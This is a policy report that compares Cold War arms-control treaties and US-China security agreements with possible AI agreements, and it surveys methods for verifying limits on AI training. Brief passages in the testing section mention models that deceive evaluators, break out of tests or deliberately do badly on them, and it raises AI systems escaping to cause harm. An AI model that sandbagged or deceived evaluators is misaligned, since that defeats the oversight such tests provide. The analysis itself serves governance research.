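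The INF Treaty of December 1987 banned all land-based missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846. Each side sent inspectors to count the other's missiles at the start, watch their destruction and confirm that bases had closed. Each could also make short-notice visits, up to 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. The inspectors named the site only after they arrived in the country, and their hosts then had nine hours to take them there.

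Up to 30 American inspectors could also live beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, east of Moscow, and up to 30 Soviet inspectors beside a plant in Utah. The Votkinsk factory still made the SS-25, a permitted missile that looked much like the banned SS-20 from the outside. The Americans installed a machine that X-rayed part of each missile inside its container, to tell the two apart without seeing the whole design.

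Even then, Washington didn't want unlimited access. American negotiators had at first demanded the right to inspect almost anywhere at short notice, partly because they expected Moscow to refuse. When Mikhail Gorbachev's government accepted very intrusive inspections in 1987, American agencies and defence companies realised that Soviet officers could visit secret American sites, and Washington reduced its demands. The final list of inspection sites included only places connected with the banned missiles.

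The treaty succeeded partly because both countries gave up the whole class of weapon, so any missile of that class that an inspector found was a violation. Barnard and colleagues had hoped much the same would be true of uranium mines. Both countries also kept thousands of longer-range missiles, so neither depended on the ones it destroyed.

The inspections ended in 2001, as planned, but the ban continued. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Inspection rights have also proved easy to withdraw. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia stopped taking part in the transparency measures of New START, a later treaty on long-range weapons, a year after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

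### A ban that nobody checked

The Biological Weapons Convention, which the superpowers signed in April 1972, bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons but does not provide for inspectors. A country that suspects another of violating the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States accepted this partly because it had already renounced biological weapons in 1969 and thought they had little military use.

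The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on it, many at Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine developer. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the truth came out only after scientists had defected and the Soviet Union had collapsed. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992.

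Former Soviet scientists later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Under a ban without inspections, a country that complies cannot prove it, so even the American decision to stop did not reassure Moscow. Governments tried for years to add inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, saying that inspectors would miss cheaters and might expose the secrets of its biotechnology companies and defence laboratories.

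AI is more like biology than missiles here. A dangerous biological experiment can take place in an ordinary building, and the same work can serve medicine or war. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that some researchers recommend norms, transparency measures and contacts between experts where formal verification is impossible. Such measures helped the two navies because both wanted fewer collisions, but they did not stop Soviet leaders from building a weapon they wanted.

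### How far AI resembles nuclear weapons

Rough parity made the agreements of 1972 possible. By then each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked, so a few more missiles added little to its security. The United States and China lack this parity in AI, since the United States has far more computing power. Reaching it might not be enough. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that additional nuclear weapons add much less once a country can retaliate, while there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. The INF Treaty is a more hopeful precedent, because the Soviet Union had more than twice as many of the banned missiles as the United States and still agreed to give them all up. The United States and China might similarly be able to ban a kind of AI system that neither relied on.

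Cold War negotiators mostly limited things they could count, such as missiles, silos and radars. An AI model is much harder to count. One with 2 trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 4 terabytes and fits on a single hard drive. The large clusters of chips needed to train it are scarce and hard to hide, like uranium plants, so an agreement would probably have to count those.

Inspectors must also be able to work without taking the other side's secrets. An American inspector at Votkinsk might learn something about a Soviet missile but couldn't leave with the missile, whereas an inspector with access to an AI model's weights could copy the model itself. The transparency problem that Coe and Vaynman describe is therefore likely to be worse for AI, unless inspectors can check chips and records without seeing the model.

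AI differs from nuclear weapons most in its value to civilians, which is why Goldstein and Salib expect giving it up to be much harder than nuclear disarmament. Its civilian value also makes cheating more tempting, because a secret model could earn money before it was put to military use. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma of governments that want to curb costly military competition without limiting civilian uses.

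This is a strong argument against disarmament in AI, but a weaker one against narrower limits. The 1946 plan would have left medical isotopes and research reactors in national hands, and the IAEA inspects civilian nuclear power stations without closing them. Governments could likewise limit only the largest training runs, or work on biological weapons, and leave existing AI services alone. But companies expect the largest runs to produce their most profitable models, so the dangerous part of AI is harder to separate from the useful part than bomb-making was from generating electricity.

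Agreements often followed a frightening event. The hotline and test ban came within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis. But the Baruch Plan failed even after Hiroshima had shown what the bomb could do. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that domestic political changes, such as a new leader, can also make arms control possible, and Gorbachev's rise in 1985 seems a clear example. In AI, the Mythos model and the Hugging Face attack have so far helped to produce a dialogue and a promised incident channel, about as much as the missile crisis produced in its first eight months. Nobody died in the Hugging Face attack, however, so the political effect may fade sooner.

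The last condition is approval at home. The Senate approved the test ban by 80 votes to 19, the ABM Treaty by 88 to 2 and the INF Treaty by 93 to 5. The hotline and the naval agreement needed no vote. The Senate never voted on SALT II, a treaty on long-range weapons, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan six months after the signing. To win over his generals in 1963, Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground tests and continued support for the weapons laboratories. A president who wanted an AI treaty would have to satisfy both the military and the private companies whose main product the treaty would limit. Truman and Stalin faced no such companies in the 1940s because nuclear weapons belonged to governments.

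## What the United States and China have done with their own security agreements

China has never accepted a numerical limit on its nuclear weapons, and neither China nor the United States lets the other inspect its military sites. Their agreements cover narrower subjects, such as the security of nuclear materials, encounters between ships and aircraft, and commercial hacking. Several worked for a time, but the related talks often stopped, usually because Beijing was protesting something else.

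### Why China stayed outside nuclear limits

When China tested its first atomic bomb in 1964, it called the 1963 test ban between the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union "a big fraud to fool the people of the world", according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). It came to accept arms control slowly, joining the IAEA in 1984 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. In September 1996, two months after its last declared nuclear test, it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Neither China nor the United States has ratified that treaty, and it is not in force.

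These treaties did not require China to give up any weapons, but they brought some foreign monitoring. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says in *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) that China has submitted 30 nuclear facilities to IAEA safeguards. China has also built ten of the 11 monitoring stations it promised for the test ban. So China accepts monitoring, at least by an international body at sites it has agreed to.

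The ministry objects, however, to joining talks with the United States and Russia on limiting the size of China's arsenal. It says asking China to do so at this stage is not "fair, reasonable, or realistic" because its nuclear force is so much smaller. China wants those two countries to make deep cuts first. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates that China has 620 warheads (Choi, 2026, *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends*). SIPRI's figures for January 2026, published by the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, are about 5,042 for the United States and 5,420 for Russia.

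A fair limit on American and Chinese nuclear weapons is hard to define. New START, the last American-Russian nuclear treaty, allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. SIPRI estimates that China has deployed only 34, so the same ceiling would have let China deploy about 45 times as many as it has now. A freeze at current numbers would have made American superiority permanent. The two countries would face the same choice between a common ceiling and a freeze if they negotiated limits on AI.

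The Chinese argument was more convincing when China's arsenal was small and hardly growing. SIPRI estimated that China had 350 warheads in January 2022. The total has risen by about three-quarters in the four years since, although it grew by only 20 last year. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) adds that China may now occasionally keep a few warheads on missiles in peacetime. The ministry denies taking part in an arms race and says China should join wider negotiations "when conditions are ripe", which is a vague condition.

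China also has more to lose than the United States if inspectors learn where its warheads are, because it has only a few hundred and relies partly on hiding them. The ministry wants transparency to be voluntary and warns that the wrong kind could undermine stability. But China has made firm promises to share military information. In 2009 it agreed with Russia to notify each other of ballistic missile launches, and in 2020 the two countries extended the agreement by ten years. China has no such agreement with the United States, although it did warn Washington before test-firing a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024.

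### The weapons laboratories

In July 1994 the State Department asked for scientific contacts between the three American nuclear weapons laboratories and their Chinese counterparts. Prindle (1998), who managed the China projects at Sandia, one of the three, describes the result in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*. The scientists worked on arms control and the protection of nuclear material. Both governments supervised the contacts closely but formally treated them as unofficial, and the United States sent China no money.

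The main project was a July 1998 demonstration near Beijing of how to guard and account for nuclear material in a vault. The Chinese institutes supplied the room, the material and the measuring equipment, and the Americans supplied sensors, alarm displays and software.

The Chinese institutes did not agree to everything the Americans suggested. In 1996 the Americans proposed studying the seismic signals from mines in both countries, to help analysts tell mining blasts from nuclear tests. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests declined because it feared the data might reveal how powerful those tests had been. The fear was reasonable. According to The Foreign Service Journal, American weapons scientists and intelligence staff visited nearly all of China's nuclear weapon facilities, and what they learned about the test tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese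 weapons more precisely.

In May 1999 a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen secrets about seven American warheads. It also alleged that senior Chinese weapons scientists had used visits to the American laboratories to collect intelligence. The United States cancelled the exchanges in the aftermath, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014). Congress also passed a law that year restricting what the Pentagon could show visiting Chinese officers.

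In *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program*, Di Capua (1999) replied that the laboratories had recognised the risk of spying from the beginning and taken precautions, which the committee did not discuss. Di Capua worked at Livermore, another of the laboratories, and was defending his own programme. But the most important document in the affair, a Chinese paper with details of the American W88 warhead, dated from 1988, well before these exchanges began. The FBI's espionage case against Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos physicist, collapsed in 2000. He admitted one count of mishandling secret data, and the judge apologised to him, as the Congressional Research Service's *China: Suspected Acquisition of U.S. Nuclear Weapon Secrets* records. China may still have stolen secrets, but there was little public evidence against the exchanges themselves.

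Cooperation on civilian nuclear security lasted much longer. *Technical Cooperation in U.S. – China Relations* (Pregenzer, 2011) describes how the two countries improved security at seven sites with radioactive material near venues for the 2008 Beijing Olympics. In 2011 they agreed to set up a nuclear security centre in Beijing, which opened in 2016. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the two countries have since organised more than 300 events through it, with over 12,000 participants.

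The centre trains people and tests equipment. It has no power to inspect anything, which is probably one reason it has outlasted several breakdowns in military relations. A joint AI safety institute might last for the same reason.

### Calls that nobody answered

In January 1998 the two defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. It provided for yearly meetings about safety at sea and in the air. Unlike the American-Soviet naval agreement of 1972, it gave ships and aircraft no rules to follow. A direct telephone line between the two presidents opened the same year.

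The line soon proved less useful than its American supporters had hoped. In May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. President Clinton said the bombing was a mistake and tried to telephone President Jiang Zemin to apologise, but Jiang did not speak to him for almost a week.

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. For hours, American officials could not reach anyone senior in Beijing. Even the ambassador, Joseph Prueher, a retired admiral who knew many Chinese officers, could not get through. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days. The maritime agreement did not help during the crisis, but in September officers from both countries met under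 it to discuss how to avoid another collision.

The two defence ministries set up their own telephone line in 2008. On 4 February 2023, soon after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and its defence ministry said a few days later that the United States had attacked a civilian airship and so had not created "the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

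China may have had different reasons for not answering in 2001 and 2023. In 2001 Chinese officials probably didn't yet know what their leaders wanted them to say. A Chinese general or minister has little freedom to improvise in a crisis, and the defence minister does not command the forces involved. In 2023 China chose not to answer. Better equipment would not have helped in either case, though a standing instruction to answer might have helped in 2001.

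The Center for American Progress, which wants a "red phone" for AI, concedes that such lines between the two countries have a "mixed history". An AI accident could easily produce a silence like the one in 2001. A Chinese official who received an American warning about a runaway system would probably have to ask several superiors before replying, and the system would keep running in the meantime.

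### Rules for ships and aircraft

In November 2014 the two defence ministries agreed on rules for close encounters. Warships should keep a safe distance, tell each other how they intend to manoeuvre and avoid aiming weapons at each other. In 2015 they added a section on encounters between aircraft. The rules are not legally binding and do not cover China's coast guard or its maritime militia, which often confront foreign vessels.

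The rules did not prevent dangerous behaviour. In September 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the USS Decatur in the South China Sea. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023, more than in the previous ten years. American officials said the number fell sharply after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. The rules had not changed, so leaders' orders evidently mattered more.

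These are American counts, and Chinese officials say American ships and aircraft cause the danger by operating so close to China. In June 2023 Li Shangfu, then defence minister, told a conference in Singapore that the best way to avoid accidents was for foreign forces to stay away from waters and airspace near China.

The Soviet Union had more reason than China does to keep a naval agreement with the United States, because the Soviet and American navies both sailed all over the world and either could harass the other. Off the Chinese coast, the United States does nearly all the surveillance. Safer encounters make that surveillance easier, so some risk of collision may suit Beijing if it discourages surveillance flights. An agreement on AI accidents should not have this problem, since either country's system could escape and harm the other country.

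### Commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to help its own companies. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying on governments and armies. They also agreed to hold ministerial meetings on cybercrime twice a year and to set up a hotline for urgent cases.

China made this promise under pressure. In May 2014, the United States had charged five Chinese army officers with hacking, and in the weeks before Xi's visit it was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies. The promise was also narrow enough for both governments to accept, because it let them continue the espionage they valued most.

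The best-known evidence on what happened next comes from the American security company FireEye, which saw Chinese groups break into about 60 networks a month in early 2013 but fewer than ten in May 2016. Much of the fall came before the agreement, which makes it weaker evidence that the agreement worked. Xi was reorganising the army and cracking down on corruption, which probably stopped some officers from hacking for private profit. The groups that remained may also have become harder to detect. Another company, CrowdStrike, reported Chinese attempts to break into American technology and drug companies within weeks of the agreement.

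By November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, had said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. A month later the United States charged two Chinese men with stealing data from dozens of technology companies while working with China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations and pointed to America's own record of spying. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so the United States had already imposed some of the economic penalties whose threat had helped produce the agreement.

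The 2015 promise did not cover most of the later intrusions that Washington blames on China, including those into American power, water and telephone networks, because their purpose was not commercial. So even while the agreement worked, it covered only part of the problem. It also left each government to judge the other's compliance on its own, with help from private companies. The two governments never set up a joint investigation that could have determined whether an intrusion was a government operation or the work of criminals. The same question would come up in a dispute about an AI-run attack.

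### From the 2023 nuclear talks to Shenzhen

On 6 November 2023 American and Chinese officials met in Washington for their first arms-control talks in about five years. The American side proposed practical ways to reduce the risk of nuclear war, but American officials later complained that China had not given a substantive answer.

No second round of talks followed. On 17 July 2024 the Chinese foreign ministry announced that China had suspended discussions about holding one. Its spokesman, Lin Jian, said American arms sales to Taiwan had damaged the political atmosphere for the talks. The State Department replied that China was making everyone less safe by refusing to keep nuclear risk separate from other disputes. Yet four months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments evidently found it easier to agree on a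 single sentence approved by their leaders than on regular meetings of experts.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Trump did not take up a Russian offer to keep to the treaty's limits for another year. He wanted "a new, improved and modernized" deal that included China, as AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports. On 6 February an American official accused China of having carried out a secret nuclear test in June 2020. China insists that it has kept to its moratorium on testing. The organisation that runs the test-ban monitoring network said it had detected nothing consistent with a test, but the network can miss very small explosions. Because the test-ban treaty is not in force, neither country can use it to request an inspection of the site.

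Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first time the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers had met together. Their joint text, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026), promises "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* notes that the leaders set no deadline or format and did not commit to a new treaty. The declaration also covers UN reform, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court, but does not mention AI.

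The leaders also repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence from the *P5 statement on preventing nuclear war and avoiding arms races* (White House, January 2022), issued by the five recognised nuclear powers. Russia, one of the five, invaded Ukraine the following month and put its nuclear forces on higher alert, so the sentence does not guarantee much.

The new dialogue would be worth having, but it does not show that China has changed its position on limits, because China has always been more willing to talk about risk than to negotiate arsenal sizes. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told AP that the meeting could at best start a process that eventually led to sustained talks on reducing arsenals.

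### Why Beijing breaks off talks

China has suspended security talks with the United States many times. These are some of the main cases:

| Date | What China suspended | Its reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1999 | Military contacts and arms-control talks | The bombing of its Belgrade embassy | Military contacts resumed in January 2000 |
| January 2010 | Military contacts | American arms sales to Taiwan | Contacts resumed later that year |
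| May 2014 | A working group on hacking | American charges against five Chinese officers | A new dialogue began after the September 2015 agreement |
| August 2022 | Talks between commanders, defence policy talks and maritime safety meetings | House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Talks resumed after the November 2023 summit |
| July 2024 | Nuclear arms-control talks | American arms sales to Taiwan | The three leaders promised a nuclear dialogue in November 2026, with no date |

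American officials tend to see talks about accidents as a safety measure that matters most when relations are bad. Chinese officials more often argue that the United States can't expect normal cooperation while it damages China's core interests, above all over Taiwan. They fear that Washington would have less reason to be careful if they kept every channel open whatever it did. Suspending talks also lets Beijing show anger without disrupting trade, and it can be reversed at the next summit.

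At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi called for open communication channels and for mechanisms to prevent and manage crises, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*. He may have meant it, but the suspensions of 2022 and 2024 both happened under his leadership. The United States has also broken off cooperation, most clearly in the case of the weapons laboratories. Its complaint in that case was at least about the exchanges themselves, whereas most of China's suspensions were over issues the talks could not have settled.

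China can accept American inspectors when refusing would do it enough harm, even when relations are bad. On 26 August 2022, three weeks after it cut off the military talks, it agreed to let American regulators inspect the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. Congress had passed a law that would have forced those companies off American stock exchanges if China kept refusing. The inspectors worked in Hong Kong that autumn and chose which files to examine. This was a commercial agreement, however, and did not involve weapons.

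The AI incident channel is not backed by any such penalty, and the September texts contain no provision for keeping it open during a dispute. Its connection to the trade talks may help keep it open, because Beijing has usually wanted those talks to continue. But past practice suggests that China might well stop answering on AI too if the United States announced a large arms sale to Taiwan. During a Taiwan crisis, an unexplained AI intrusion into a Chinese military network would also look most like the start of an American attack.

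## Could either side check the other?

Neither the United States nor China could reliably check today whether the other was complying with an agreement on AI training. Each can see the other's large data centres from space and test the models the other's companies publish, but neither can tell from outside what the chips in a data centre are computing. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that a pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Each country would still need enough confidence that the other was holding back.

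*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem in two. Inspectors have to confirm that the work a country declares follows the rules, and that the country isn't doing other large-scale work in known or hidden data centres. A country planning to cheat would do so wherever inspectors were least likely to catch it. If they would catch 95% of violations in known data centres but find only 30% of hidden sites, the country would build a hidden site and face a 30% chance of getting caught. In the earlier example of a country arming in secret, a 30% chance was too low to deter it.

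| What inspectors could use | What it reveals | What secrets it could expose | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | How many chips a country has and who bought them | Companies' plans and military orders | Partial national records; no joint register |
| Satellite images of buildings and heat | Where large data centres are and roughly how big | Little that a rival can't already see | In use |
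| Power meters inside data centres | How hard the chips are working | When a company is training a new model | Treaty versions only proposed |
| Guards and cameras at data-centre gates | Whether chips enter or leave | The site's layout and equipment | Joint monitoring only proposed |
| Security features in chips | Which program a chip ran | The program and model, if the feature has a flaw | Basic features exist; treaty use unproven |
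| Devices on network cables | Whether traffic matches the declared work | Customers' data, if the device has a flaw | Small pilots |
| Rerunning part of a training run | Whether the developer trained the model as declared | The model, code and training data | Small pilots |
| Model tests | What a model can do | The test questions and the model's weaknesses | In use at home; no joint US-China tests |
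| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden projects and false records | Anything the person knows | Usable soon, but of uncertain value |

### Counting chips

An inspector could compare the number of chips a country has made or bought with the number in its declared data centres. If a country has obtained a million chips and declares 990,000, the missing 10,000 might be broken or in storage, but they would be enough for a very large training run. The count would therefore have to be accurate to better than 1%. TSMC's records would cover most leading chips, but Beijing would have to give inspectors the production records of the factories that make Huawei's.

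Governments already track chips, but Washington tracks them mainly to keep them away from China. On 15 November 2026 the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners had signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The signatories agreed to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. China's foreign ministry objected to such closed groupings. Beijing is unlikely to give its production figures to governments that use such records to restrict its chip supply.

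Both governments could watch the gates of declared sites to make sure no chips left. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this as highly feasible within two years, because data centres already have fences and cameras that the two countries could monitor together. START, an American-Russian missile treaty, used similar monitoring. Inspectors would probably also install their own cameras inside, pointed at the chips.

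### A fast run and a slow one

Suppose the two countries agreed to require permission for any training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations, the same figure used in California's law and China's draft export controls. A chip that can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second does 4 × 10¹⁴ when working at 40% of its capacity. A training run at the limit would therefore need 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days.

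| | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the run | 29 days | 290 days |
| Power, at 1.5 kW per chip including cooling and other overheads | 150 MW | 15 MW |
| Total electricity | About 104 GWh | About 104 GWh |
| Price of the chips, at about $31,000 each | $3.1 billion | $310 million |

The larger site would be hard to miss. It draws as much power as roughly 120,000 American homes, so it needs a major grid connection and enough cooling to remove nearly all that power as heat. The smaller site uses the same amount of electricity in total but draws only a tenth as much power at any moment. That is 15 MW, the same as many ordinary data centres and factories. An inspector would be more likely to notice the purchase of its 10,000 chips than the power they used.

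The disadvantages of the slow run for a cheater are that an employee or a spy has ten times as long to report it, and that the model would be out of date when it was finished. If the number of calculations needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, as in the estimate Scher and colleagues cite, a competitor starting on day 290 could match the model with about 40% as many calculations.

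Finding a 150 MW data centre also doesn't show whether it is training a banned model or answering customers' questions with an old one. Scher and colleagues would look for clues in its power use, heat and network traffic. They would also allow limits on the connections between chips, so that a site could run existing models but not train large ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that power readings are harder to interpret if a site mixes old and new chips, or AI chips with other kinds.

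A lower cap would be much harder to check from outside. The MIRI treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, and 1,000 chips drawing 1.5 MW could complete a run of that size in 29 days. Satellites would not pick out a cluster that small, which helps explain why the draft would require every cluster larger than 16 H100 chips to be moved to a monitored site. The methods Baker and colleagues assess are meant to detect work on thousands of chips over several months, and might not catch a run this small.

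### Looking inside a data centre

Some AI chips already have security features that let them block unapproved software or keep data encrypted while they process it. In principle, such a chip could produce a signed record of the program it ran. But Chinese officials would have to trust Nvidia's chips, and American officials would have to trust Huawei's. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. If engineers had to design new features, it would be several years before enough chips had them.

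Devices outside the chips could be simpler, and engineers could add them to existing data centres. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have designed one that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It uses hashes, short strings computed from data that change if the data change but do not reveal them. The check would work like this:

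1. The device removes places in the traffic where the operator could hide a message, computes a hash of the rest and sends only the hash to the inspector.
2. The operator stores the original data.
3. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes, and the operator sends the matching data to a secure facility.
4. The facility reruns the computation and reports whether it matches what the operator declared, without showing the data to the inspector.

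Neither country has to trust a processor that the other one built, because simple optical splitters let each see what the other's equipment sends.

Checking a random sample of records can help the inspector catch large-scale cheating. If one record in 1,000 is false, a sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance of including at least one false record. If only one in 100,000 is false, the chance drops to about 3%, so sampling could easily miss a single conversation about making a pathogen.

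A more basic limit is that the device would not directly stop secret work, though it would make it hard to send the results out of the data centre unnoticed. Cankaya and colleagues are studying additional devices for the cables between chips. They assume that someone is guarding the building, and they do not try to find undeclared sites.

Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a version of this check for companies that pay someone else to train or run a model. The provider records hashes and intermediate results, and the customer recomputes selected blocks inside secure hardware. The results need to match only within a small margin, because different chips round numbers slightly differently. Repeating even 1% of the 10²⁶-operation run would keep 1,000 chips busy for 29 days.

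Checking a model's answers with mathematical proofs might take fewer resources. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the operator commits in advance to the model's weights and to the intermediate values of a calculation, which the inspector then spot-checks. But the inspector has to know the model's architecture. China's draft export controls would restrict exporting the architecture of its most powerful models, so Beijing would probably need to make an exception.

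Harack and colleagues suggest that the secure facility could be a data centre in a neutral country, which the two governments would build and guard together. Nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. Each government might insist on being able to wipe the data centre's memory in an emergency. Construction could start now, but Harack and colleagues know of no public solution robust enough to protect such valuable data from spies.

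Engineers are testing some parts of a verification system. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network devices with recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. A startup, Lucid Computing, is testing mechanisms on racks of H100s, while a government-funded team tries to defeat them and publishes both failures and successes. Amodo is describing its own field, so its confidence that verification is possible deserves some caution. One rack holds dozens of chips, while the larger site in the example has 100,000.

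### Testing the models

Model tests are further along. The US testing office, CAISI, said in May 2026 that it had carried out about 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech* ("The US government steps up oversight of AI developed by tech companies"). Carnegie Endowment researchers think exchanging methods of testing for dangerous abilities could be one of the most valuable results of US-China talks. The governments could compare methods without showing each other their models.

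Both governments would first have to learn more about their own countries' AI laboratories. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* ("How the two superpowers will tame AI") puts the annual budget of CAISI, the American testing body, at $15 million, against nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. In China, many of the best technical experts work at private research institutes that can't demand access to companies' most advanced models. The Chinese government has sent officials from the CAC and the NDRC to laboratories to discuss possible limits on releasing such models, but it has no central body for testing them.

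No outside evaluator has a legal right to ongoing access to training in China, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Version 3.0 of China's national safety framework recommends that developers check safety during training and warns of models that deceive evaluators or break out of tests, but like earlier versions, it is only guidance. American evaluators depend on voluntary agreements too.

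Joint tests would expose secrets on both sides, because detailed questions about pathogens or software flaws show what a government knows and the answers show where a model is vulnerable. Harack and colleagues want governments to keep some of the questions secret from developers. Inspectors would also need proof that the model they tested is the one the company uses. A capable model might also deliberately do badly on the tests.

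### What weakens the checks

More efficient training makes any fixed cap less useful. After two years of the threefold yearly improvement described above, developers could match today's 10²⁶-calculation model with a ninth of the calculations. That would take about 11,000 chips running for 29 days and drawing 17 MW, little more than the slow run's site draws today. The two governments could keep lowering the cap, but each cut would make violations harder to detect.

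Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train one model across several data centres with little loss of efficiency, and conclude that an agreement would have to cover small sites as well as large ones. Rented computing power adds a legal problem, because the chips may be in a third country where neither American nor Chinese inspectors have a right of entry. The two governments would need that country's consent, or at least the cloud company's customer records.

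A check on training compute alone would miss distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another company's model. The best evidence of distillation is usually in the records of the company whose model was copied. That company can see suspicious requests but not what the developer did with the answers. An inspector with access to the developer's training data might be able to settle disputes like the one between Washington and Beijing in September, but no neutral inspector has that access.

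Once a model's weights are openly released, nobody can confirm that every copy keeps its safeguards or that its users follow the rules. Harack and colleagues warn that rules on later training and use may achieve little without strict control of copies. An agreement that relied on such rules would therefore have to restrict the release of the most dangerous weights, which would hurt Chinese developers more than American ones.

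### A promise about strikes

The Shenzhen understanding, that humans must take part in major military decisions, would be much harder to check than a cap on training. A large training run takes weeks, requires chips, buildings and power, and leaves records. A commander can approve a strike in seconds, and the missile looks the same whether a person or a machine chose the target.

Harack and colleagues judge that governments cannot yet verify rules on computing in data centres but could after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they rate verification as "very limited" now and "limited" after the same effort.

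One option is to show an inspector that a weapon's AI has no way to fire it. The inspector would have to study the weapon's design, which could help an enemy defeat it, and the army could change the hardware or software after the inspection. Proving that a weapon contains an approved model would require hardware that does not yet exist.

Alternatively, the weapon could keep a log. It would send out hashes of its records as it operated, and a neutral facility would examine the full records later, perhaps after the war. This needs no speculative technology. The log could show that an officer approved each strike and how many seconds that took, but not whether the officer thought about the decision or simply accepted the machine's advice. The facility would also discover any violation in the log too late to prevent the strike.

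Inspectors would also need to know which decisions the promise covers. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that armies need clear limits on which decisions must be left to humans. The two governments could at least publish their procedures for approving strikes and let each other's officers ask about them. Each government would then know the other's rules, but not whether commanders would follow them in a war.

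### How long it would take

Estimates of how long verification technology would take vary partly because they describe different stages of development. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration of their device in a few months. Harack and colleagues say governments might deploy devices outside the chips after as little as several months of focused work, and could have a robust system for data centres within a few years with a serious effort.

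Baker and colleagues are more cautious and give no date. They think states could eventually build six largely independent kinds of check: security features in chips, network devices, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. But they expect that cheaters could get round the first three until research has progressed substantially. The last three need less preparation, although their success would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal those people were. The disagreement is partly one of emphasis, since the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage helped write both papers.

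A more recent paper by Chinese and Western researchers, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), is also cautious. They say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing. They want the two countries to consider how to do that research in a way both can trust, because each would suspect a device that the other had designed alone.

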